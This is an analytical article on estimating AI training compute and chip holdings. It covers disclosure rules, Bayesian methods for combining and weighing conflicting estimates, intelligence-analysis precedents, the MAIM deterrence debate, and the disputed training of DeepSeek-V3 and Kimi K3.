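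The European Union comes closest to requiring a compute figure. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the training compute and show regulators the documentation on request. These duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them.

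*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The pending FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but that one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. Regulators would need the developer's own figures to apply the 10²⁶ threshold, because outside evidence can be inconclusive. Epoch's two sets of evidence for GPT-4.5, for example, put the model on opposite sides of it.

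### Should companies disclose unreleased models?

The America First Policy Institute argues that federal policy has a loophole for unreleased models. The June order offers early access to models that a company plans to release, but only vaguely covers those still in development. When the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, its letter reportedly named only those two models, so foreign employees could still have used a more capable successor. The government knows nothing about the models of a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released one.

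AFPI worries that a foreign government could steal a model more capable than anything American defenders have, or that an employee could misuse it. It wants developers to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that matches or beats their own best on the government's classified tests. The government could get this information by extending the voluntary framework, by requiring access, or by having companies report regularly on their best internal models. These reports could include test scores and the compute used to run the models.

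The case for some disclosure is strong, because outsiders have no other dependable way to learn about these models. But the proposed trigger could be hard to apply. Developers improve their models constantly, so they might have to report every small gain, and they can't report capabilities they haven't tested for. Government access would also give spies another place to steal a model from.

AFPI's claims about employees are weaker. It says that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that perhaps as many as 50% are unvetted Chinese nationals. The 50% figure could be right only if nearly all the foreign researchers were Chinese. Nationality is also poor evidence that a particular person is a spy.

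The government may not be ready to use what it receives, either. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Regular reports would require less work from the center than testing every internal model, which makes them the most practical of the three options. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a related requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Neither proposal would give Washington any information about Chinese labs' internal models.

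### Military and government use

Procurement documents offer some evidence of military deployment. On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The work was to take about a year and be done mostly in the Washington area.

The Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 of the contract's $200 million headline value at the time of the award. If OpenAI spent it all on compute at $2 per H100-hour, the obligated amount would pay for about 114 chips for a year, and the full $200 million would pay for about 11,400. The announcement is good evidence of a relationship between the Pentagon and OpenAI, but it doesn't name a model or show how many people would use it. Classified contracts might not appear in public at all.

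Like other procurement notices, Chinese military tenders that mention an AI model show only what the buyer wanted. Open weights make this evidence even weaker, because a military unit can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own computers without a contract with the company, which may not know about it.

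## Why estimates conflict and how to combine them

Estimates made by different methods will disagree. The right way to combine them depends on why they disagree, so averaging is not always right. They may describe different things or rest on different assumptions. Even estimates that agree may come from the same source, and any source may have an interest in the answer or be lying.

### Causes of conflict

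Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5.5% to 15%, and they could all be accurate. The 15% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which sorts about 500 large systems by the country they were in as of March 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and leaves out systems that had less than 1% of the leading system's performance when they opened. Epoch AI estimates China's share at about 10% by location and 5.5% by owner. None of the three figures measures who uses the chips.

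Dates and units cause similar confusion. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, so two accurate figures for the largest cluster can differ by a factor of two if one is nine months older. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speeds can make as much difference. Part of the argument over DeepSeek-V3 arose because some people compared the cost of one training run with a company's total spending.

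Two analysts estimating the same quantity may still disagree because they made different assumptions about something neither could observe. The easiest way to check is to put one analyst's assumption into the other's calculation. Using Jensen Huang's price, for example, raises Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's Hopper sales by about a fifth. The disagreement is then about prices, and an analyst can look for invoices. Other assumptions are harder to check, such as the share of chip smuggling that investigators have found, and an estimate's range has to reflect that uncertainty.

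Circular reporting is more dangerous because it looks like confirmation. A likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, helps show the effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a secret cluster, or odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports the cluster, and the analyst considers such a report three times as likely if the cluster exists. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or 43%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise this to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if both reporters spoke to the same official, the second article adds no evidence and the probability stays at 43%. If two reports give the same figure to three digits or make the same mistake, that is a good clue that they share a source.

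The same arithmetic applies to sources with a stake in what they report. If a company would announce a record-breaking cluster 90% of the time when it had one and 60% of the time when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and an announcement should raise the estimated probability that the cluster exists from 20% to just 27%. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Amazon presumably wants to look big, so its count of its Trainium2 chips was more credible because it was well below Epoch's estimate.

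Asking people with a stake in an estimate to be fair may not help much. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which people played expert witnesses and received letters from either the defense or the prosecution. The letters biased their assessments, and telling them to consider evidence on both sides did not remove the bias. Getting a second estimate from someone with a different interest is probably safer.

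Analysts need to treat deception separately because a rival can choose a false number that fits everything an analyst can check, and can plant it in several places. The analyst should therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if a rival had arranged it. If it would be just as likely as if the report were true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the analyst can't use the evidence to distinguish a true report from a planted one.

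### Merging two numbers

Before combining estimates, an analyst should first make sure that they all describe the same quantity, date and unit, and then trace each one to its origin. An average of two different quantities isn't an estimate of either. For instance, averaging the US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's output with SemiAnalysis's would be pointless if the department counted only chips that China could make without foreign parts.

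Suppose two independent estimates of a training run survive these checks. Estimate A is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its author is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3. Estimate B is 1 × 10²⁵, within a factor of 10. Errors in this field usually come from multiplying uncertain numbers, so analysts should work with logarithms, which treat "three times too high" and "three times too low" as errors of equal size. The more precise estimate gets more weight:

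weight = 1 ÷ (log of the factor)²

- A: log 3 ≈ 0.48, so the weight is about 4.4
- B: log 10 = 1, so the weight is 1

The logarithms of the two estimates are 25.48 and 25. Their weighted average is

(4.4 × 25.48 + 1 × 25) ÷ 5.4 ≈ 25.39

which corresponds to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The log of the new factor is 1 ÷ √5.4 ≈ 0.43, so the combined estimate is good to within a factor of 2.7. An ordinary average would have given 2 × 10²⁵ and treated the much weaker estimate as equally good.

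Even though B is independent, it narrows the uncertainty only slightly, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2.7. If both estimates instead relied on the same leaked document, B would add almost nothing. In the simplest case, B would contain all of A's error plus some unrelated error. The correct weight for B would then be zero, and the combined estimate would return to 3 × 10²⁵ within a factor of 3.

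Treating estimates as independent does more damage when many reports repeat one leak. An analyst who combined five such press reports as independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3, would think the result was accurate to within a factor of 1.6, when it would be no more accurate than the leak.

Weighting doesn't remove a known bias either. Epoch's benchmark method puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take roughly a factor of 5. The cluster evidence suggests 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶, with a midpoint on the log scale of 2.6 × 10²⁶. Treating the cluster range as a 90% range, the weighting formula gives a combined estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁶. But the benchmark figure is probably too low, because GPT-4.5 was weak for its size. The analyst should correct for that before combining the two estimates, or leave the benchmark one out.

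### What an empty search is worth

Much evidence about rivals consists of not finding something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden data center, and a search turns up nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

chance of a hidden site = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find a site if there were one. (The formula assumes that the search never mistakes an innocent building for a hidden site.)

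Among 100 countries like this one, 20 would have a hidden site. A search that detects hidden sites 80% of the time would find 16 of them. Of the 84 countries where it found nothing, 4 would have a site, so the chance of a hidden site after an empty search falls to about 5%. A search that works 30% of the time would find only 6 sites. Of the remaining 94 countries, 14 would have one, so the chance would still be about 15%.

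A search that finds nothing is therefore only as informative as its detection rate for the kind of site in question. A satellite survey that reliably finds undisguised sites above 10 MW may provide very little evidence about smaller or buried ones.

Repeating a search helps if the second one can fail for different reasons. Another independent search with a 30% detection rate would reduce the 15% to 11% if it found nothing. But if the first search failed because the cooling equipment was underground, more images of the surface will miss it too. Looking for the chips in sales records would be a better use of the analyst's time.

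### How US agencies express uncertainty

Vague words can hide or create disagreement. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what they had meant by it. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) reports that the answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

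Agencies have tried to solve this with numbers for decades. In January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its major product lines. The current rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms. This is the more common one:

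| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also separate probability from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. They must not state both in the same sentence. After the weaker of the two searches above, an analyst could write, "The country is very unlikely to have a hidden data center. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has tested the search on sites of this size." Without the second sentence, a reader might decide that no further search is needed.

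The directive addresses most of the causes of conflicting estimates described above. It requires analysts to describe their sources' access, motives and possible bias, consider whether someone is deceiving them, keep assumptions separate from evidence, and assess plausible alternatives. They should also explain what evidence would change their minds. Few public estimates of AI compute meet this standard, although those from Epoch come fairly close.

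Agencies have found the rules hard to apply consistently. Researchers at the National Intelligence University say this is partly because the directive didn't define levels of confidence, so "high confidence" can mean different things at different agencies. Judging whether a report meets the standards is also difficult. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used criteria based on the directive to score 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual scores were unreliable, but averaging scores across a group raised reliability to good or excellent. The study recommends at least three raters, and notes that real problems would be harder.

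### Do the profession's techniques improve accuracy?

The best-known technique for choosing between explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. If a lab with few known chips releases a strong model, the columns might be hidden chips, distillation and better training methods. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, then adds up only the negative ratings and picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

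The scoring counts only evidence against a hypothesis, so it can rank a poorly supported hypothesis above a well-supported one. For example, if four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, it scores −2. A rival hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1 and ranks higher. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they also count evidence for a hypothesis.

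Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested Heuer's technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given each tribe's size and how common 12 traits were in it. Half had just learned the technique and used it, and the other half worked however they liked.

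The technique did not improve accuracy, although analysts who used it were much better at recognizing which traits were informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for analysts who didn't use it and 0.33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the technique did harm. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with the technique and 154% without it.

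Simple arithmetic worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from groups of just two or three people. Part of the benefit was mechanical, because averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But only averaging the analysts' answers brought the tribes closer to the right order of likelihood.

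This was a single exercise with fairly inexperienced analysts, who averaged about 14 months on the job. They received all the relevant probabilities and could assume that the detainee was telling the truth. An analyst studying a Chinese lab has neither advantage. Heuer became interested in alternative explanations because of a dispute over whether a Soviet defector was a plant, and the technique might be more useful in cases like that, but only a test could show whether it is. Heuer doubted that a test was necessary, and wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore experiments that didn't copy the technique exactly as agencies use it.

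Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies adopted such methods because respected insiders endorsed them. They have a stake in the argument because they study the statistical methods they recommend instead, but they are right that a method Congress has effectively required since 2004 should have better evidence behind it. Experiments in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* also suggest that people may do better if the layout of Heuer's table is swapped, with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns.

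Another tool is to have a competing team study the same evidence. In the most famous case, in 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. One panel, Team B, concluded that the CIA had underrated Soviet ambitions. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

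Team B also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. The Bayes calculation shows that failing to find such a system can't make its existence more likely, though it can leave the probability unchanged if the search had no chance of success.

One episode doesn't show that rival teams fail in general. But most of Team B's members were already known for hawkish views, and a team chosen that way is just another source with a stake in the answer. Independent teams are more likely to help if they write down their estimates before seeing each other's work, because averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones.

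### Two precedents: German tanks and the missile gap

During World War II, the Allies needed to know how many tanks Germany was building. Spies watched factories and soldiers counted tanks on the battlefield, but economists in London had the simpler idea of estimating production from serial numbers. German manufacturers stamped these on their equipment, and the Allies could read them off captured tanks. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the method.

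If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upward, and captured tanks are a random sample, a good estimate of the total is

total ≈ highest number + (highest number ÷ tanks captured) − 1

The highest number in a sample is probably below the true total by about the average gap between the numbers in the sample. In an example from Statistical Consultants Ltd, the highest of ten serial numbers is 232. The formula gives 232 + 23.2 − 1 ≈ 254, and the true total is 255, though an estimate from ten numbers would typically be off by about 23.

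According to the same source, conventional intelligence put German tank production at around 1,400 a month between June 1940 and September 1942. The estimate from serial numbers was 246, and German records found after the war showed 245. (Other accounts give figures about ten tanks higher.) The serial-number method was less accurate for single months. Its estimate for June 1940 was 169 tanks, when Germany made 122, but this was still much closer than the conventional estimate of 1,000.

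An average of the serial-number and conventional estimates of German tank production would have been more than three times the true figure. The serial-number method worked better because German factories numbered parts for their own purposes and did not know the enemy was using the numbers. Permits for backup generators are useful evidence about data centers for much the same reason.

The formula itself would be harder to use on AI chips. Analysts might be able to use serial numbers from a smuggled cluster to estimate how many chips Nvidia made, but not how many reached China. They could estimate Huawei's output the same way if Huawei numbers its chips in sequence and they can get a reasonably random sample. Huawei could easily prevent this by assigning numbers at random.

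The "missile gap" was a different kind of failure. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, and the Air Force thought they had about 120. By September, after studying photographs from the new Corona satellites, the agencies had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still more than the roughly four the Soviets actually had.

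Nearly every cause of conflicting estimates contributed to the disagreement over Soviet missile numbers. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but many politicians took this as a forecast of how many they would build. Air Force officers, who gave the highest figures, wanted more bombers and missiles of their own. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production that didn't exist. American spy planes had found almost no deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so analysts couldn't rule out a large force.

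People can easily make the same mistake with an estimate of a rival's computing capacity, confusing what the rival could train with what it will train. The missile gap also shows that averaging estimates doesn't correct a bad assumption they all share. In June 1961, every number in the agencies' main range was more than ten times too high, and the agencies corrected the range only when better evidence arrived.

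### Acting before the evidence is clear

Governments may have to act while their estimates are still poor, and one influential proposal would make errors very dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it can give the rival permanent dominance. They argue that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from trying, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers.

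MAIM works only if each state can see what the other is doing, and Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states can't see well enough. Washington might notice China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack a project that didn't exist. Or it might count chips and data centers carefully and miss a new algorithm that needed far fewer of them. Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, which surprised many American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also happen too quickly for spies to report, or in one of many scattered labs. Threatened states would have a strong reason to hide their progress, and a spy who can monitor a rival's project may also be able to steal from it.

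In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly objects that the proposal's red lines, the steps that would trigger sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor.

The earlier search example shows why observation matters so much. Suppose a government has to choose between attacking and doing nothing, and an attack would certainly work. If it wants to minimize expected harm, it should attack when

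chance of a dangerous project > cost of a mistaken attack ÷ (cost of a mistaken attack + cost of missing a real project)

If missing a real project would be ten times as bad as attacking by mistake, the threshold for attacking is a probability of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, that the project exists. A government that started at 20% and found nothing in the search with the 30% detection rate would still put that probability at 15%, so it would attack. If it found nothing in the better search, it would put the probability at 5% and hold back.

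A government that feared for its survival might consider a missed project 100 times as bad. The threshold would then be about 1%, and even the better search wouldn't bring the estimate that low. Getting from 20% to below 1% would take a search that finds hidden projects at least 96% of the time. No public method has been shown to come close to that rate for sites that a government is trying to hide.

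Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility could cause a mistaken attack, but reply that this danger comes with any race to superintelligence. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed inspections, regular talks and a gradual series of responses would make the situation safer. Their main red line is AI research that runs without human involvement, which they think would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They add that deterrence doesn't require precise red lines. (Hendrycks is also editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism.)

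The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger. In the example, a government that didn't search would attack on its initial 20% suspicion, so better observation makes an attack less likely. Milder responses reduce the harm from a mistake, but they also lower the threshold for action, so a government might sabotage harmless projects more often, and its rival might retaliate.

It is less convincing about whether states could detect automated research in time. If the research takes years and needs enormous data centers, inspectors and satellites have a reasonable chance of noticing it. If it takes weeks, or runs on chips that were serving customers the day before, they may not. Inspections could settle fears about a giant cluster more easily than fears about a new algorithm, because inspectors could count the chips but a lab could keep the algorithm secret.

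## Two disputed training runs: DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models unsettled American officials and investors because they did better than many people expected from companies with limited access to chips. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and said that training it cost less than $6 million. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 without naming the chips it trained the model on in either the launch post or the model card. People argued about V3 mostly because they were comparing different quantities, whereas they disagree about what happened with K3.

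### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report doesn't list what the company paid. It multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million H800-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its connections to other chips are slower, but it has the same peak speed in the number formats that matter for training. DeepSeek said it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to provide that many hours. Pre-training took about 96% of the time.

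DeepSeek disclosed enough to check the hours against the model. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At full 16-bit speed, H800s would do 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours, so utilization was about 33%. Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B imply 35%, so DeepSeek's total is plausible. It may even look high, because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast on these chips. Measured against that speed, utilization was only 17%.

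If DeepSeek hid part of this run, at least one of its reported numbers is false. The obvious one to suspect is the token count, because outsiders can't check it. Training on 30 trillion tokens at the same efficiency would have cost about $11 million by the same method. Hiding that would be a serious misstatement, but the cost would still be far below the billions that critics had in mind.

### The larger estimates

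In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. It believed roughly 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s and the rest were mostly H20s. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million.

These figures describe a stock of equipment that served many purposes over several years, including experiments, inference and High-Flyer's trading, so they don't contradict a training run that cost $5.6 million. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described would be 4% of the total. At $30,000 each, buying those chips would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the stated cost of the run. DeepSeek's report also says that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people left that out when they repeated the number.

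SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips changed meaning as it spread. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis objected that not all Hopper chips are H100s. The mix it described includes H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so the total comes to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents, about half of Wang's figure. SemiAnalysis didn't show how it counted the chips, so outsiders can't check even the lower figure.

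The mix also matters because only the H100s would suggest that DeepSeek had got around the controls, by smuggling or by using chips abroad. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when SemiAnalysis published its estimate. DeepSeek didn't need H100s for V3's final run. If it did have 20,000 H800s and H100s, it could have completed that run on them in six days at the same efficiency.

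*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, said that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted from export to China. "Reportedly" means that the committee was repeating other people's claims, so its report shouldn't count as a second source. Washington had restricted the H20 only that month, so the chips "currently" restricted could include H20s that a company had bought legally.

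Two months later, Reuters quoted a senior US official as saying that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official was defending the controls and Nvidia was defending its sales, and neither published evidence.

### What is still missing, and what came out later

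DeepSeek has never said what it spent on everything besides its final runs. Denain and Wu found that three other developers spent four to ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. If the same range applied to V3, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $22 million to $56 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion, spread over four years, comes to $400 million a year. Serving users, trading and training other models could explain much of the gap. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated the number of chips. No public evidence shows which explanation matters most.

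In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of training V3, though some headlines presented it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek also acknowledged running preparatory experiments on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, so the cluster it had described for V3 wasn't all of its hardware. The paper's supplementary material says that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though DeepSeek denied collecting them deliberately.

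Another apparent confirmation came in January 2026, when the chairman of the House committee released extracts from Nvidia's records. They showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and one included the claim that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's technical report. Nvidia's engineers may well have known the true figure, but this line looks copied and adds nothing to what DeepSeek had already claimed.

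In February 2026, another senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. If the claim is true, DeepSeek had obtained banned chips by then. But it is weak evidence about V3, which DeepSeek trained when Blackwells had barely begun to ship.

### Four accounts of Kimi K3's chips

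Moonshot, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Quartz reports that six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using banned chips and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Within about a week, Bloomberg and The Information each published an account of Moonshot's hardware. The Next Web relays Bloomberg's, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* relays The Information's. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covers the fourth account, which Bloomberg published in November.

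| Date (2026) | Source | Claim | Public evidence | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Michael Kratsios | Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, used GB300s in Thailand and distilled Fable | None | Moonshot denies distillation |
| Late July | Bloomberg | Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, reportedly H200s | Unnamed sources | Alibaba disputes the type of chip but not the deal |
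| Late July | The Information | Moonshot used Blackwell chips in two Chinese firms' data centers to train K3 | Unnamed sources | None in Tom's Hardware's account |
| November 10 | Bloomberg | Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in China | Financing documents | Moonshot disputes the documents |

The GB300 and B300 both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. A GB300 combines Blackwell chips with an Nvidia general-purpose processor.

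Kratsios made a less specific claim than some later coverage suggests. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired and accessed GB300s "likely to train its AI models", but he didn't say in that passage that it had trained K3 on them. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, describes the allegation as a claim that Moonshot trained K3 with restricted GB300s outside China. Stan also says that the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips for K3.

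The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that Kratsios published no evidence. He may have had classified intelligence that he couldn't release. But the administration was also threatening sanctions, and bills against unauthorized distillation were moving through Congress, so the accusation was politically useful whether or not it was accurate.

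Bloomberg's account of the Alibaba chips has better support, because Alibaba had the chance to deny the whole arrangement but denied only that the chips were H200s, and declined to say what they were. The denial could be true without changing the chips' peak computing power, since H100s and H800s are as fast at their peak as H200s. Alibaba also had a reason to be careful about H200s, because both Washington and Beijing had restricted them. Bloomberg couldn't establish where the chips were, and chips "from Alibaba" needn't be in China, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and then rent out the capacity in China.

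According to The Information's sources, neither of the two Chinese firms had enough Blackwells for K3, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centers. Those servers are probably not the machines Kratsios described, because Nvidia usually sells GB300s in racks of 72. The same sources say that Moonshot serves K3 to users on H20s. According to Moonshot's model card, the company ran some benchmarks on H20s where the official test uses H100s. This supports the claim that Moonshot has H20s, but it doesn't show which chips Moonshot used to train K3.

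### What the arithmetic can and can't settle

K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Its launch post and model card don't give the number of training tokens, but the previous model, K2, offers some guidance. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose that Moonshot roughly doubled the number of tokens for K3, to 30 trillion:

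6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That would be about six times as much compute as K2 used and slightly less than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. How long the run would take depends on the hardware. The following figures assume 35% utilization at 16-bit speed and count each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, the ratio Epoch uses for the B200.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
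|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s | 20,000 | 31 days |
| 8,000 Blackwell chips | 20,000 | 31 days |
| 20,000 H20s | 3,000 | 7 months |
| 32 servers with eight B300s each | 640 | 2.7 years |

Both the Alibaba account and the Blackwell account are therefore feasible, and changing the assumptions doesn't help choose between them. 20,000 H200s would need 16 days to train on 15.5 trillion tokens, the number used for K2, and about two months to train on 60 trillion. If linking servers across data centers cut utilization to 20%, 8,000 Blackwells would still finish the 30-trillion-token run in 55 days. Moonshot had a year between K2 and K3, which is long enough for any of these runs.

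By this calculation, 20,000 H20s would have been too slow to pre-train K3 comfortably on their own. If Alibaba's chips were H20s, Moonshot probably needed other hardware too. Alibaba could therefore narrow the possibilities a great deal by naming the chip.

The estimate also leaves out most of post-training, which seems to have been large. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computers in which the model practices tasks) during training and evaluation. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens, and Moonshot trained on every attempt, generating the attempts and training on them would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11% of the pre-training estimate. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, it would be 45%. Both lengths are guesses, but post-training could easily have occupied a second cluster.

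### The server documents

Bloomberg's November report describes financing documents for a deal signed in August, after K3's launch, so the deal can't show how Moonshot trained K3. The servers in the deal would also have been too few, since they would need almost three years to repeat the run in the example above. At most, the documents show what Moonshot may have used afterward, perhaps for experiments or serving users.

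They are unusually specific, though. Stan reports that the 32 Super Micro servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, and that the rental was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% above the American rate. Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, owned the servers. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcohol, and the documents don't show where that company got them.

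Moonshot says that the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, and that it took no part in the financing. The company would have reason to say this even if it weren't true, because it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027 and US sanctions could drive away investors.

But the documents don't prove that Moonshot was the customer. Lingmeixin took a 200 million yuan loan from a Beijing bank and offered the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. A borrower benefits from having a well-known customer, so the loan and the servers could be real even if the contract wasn't what Lingmeixin claimed. The bank presumably checked, but outsiders don't know how carefully.

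Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Someone might have removed it to hide a customer or to correct a false entry, so the removal is weak evidence for either explanation. Nvidia and Super Micro said they don't do business with the companies involved. Their statements are also compatible with both explanations, since smugglers and resellers can pass on servers without the manufacturer's knowledge.

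### Did Moonshot distill Fable?

Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. He described an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture.

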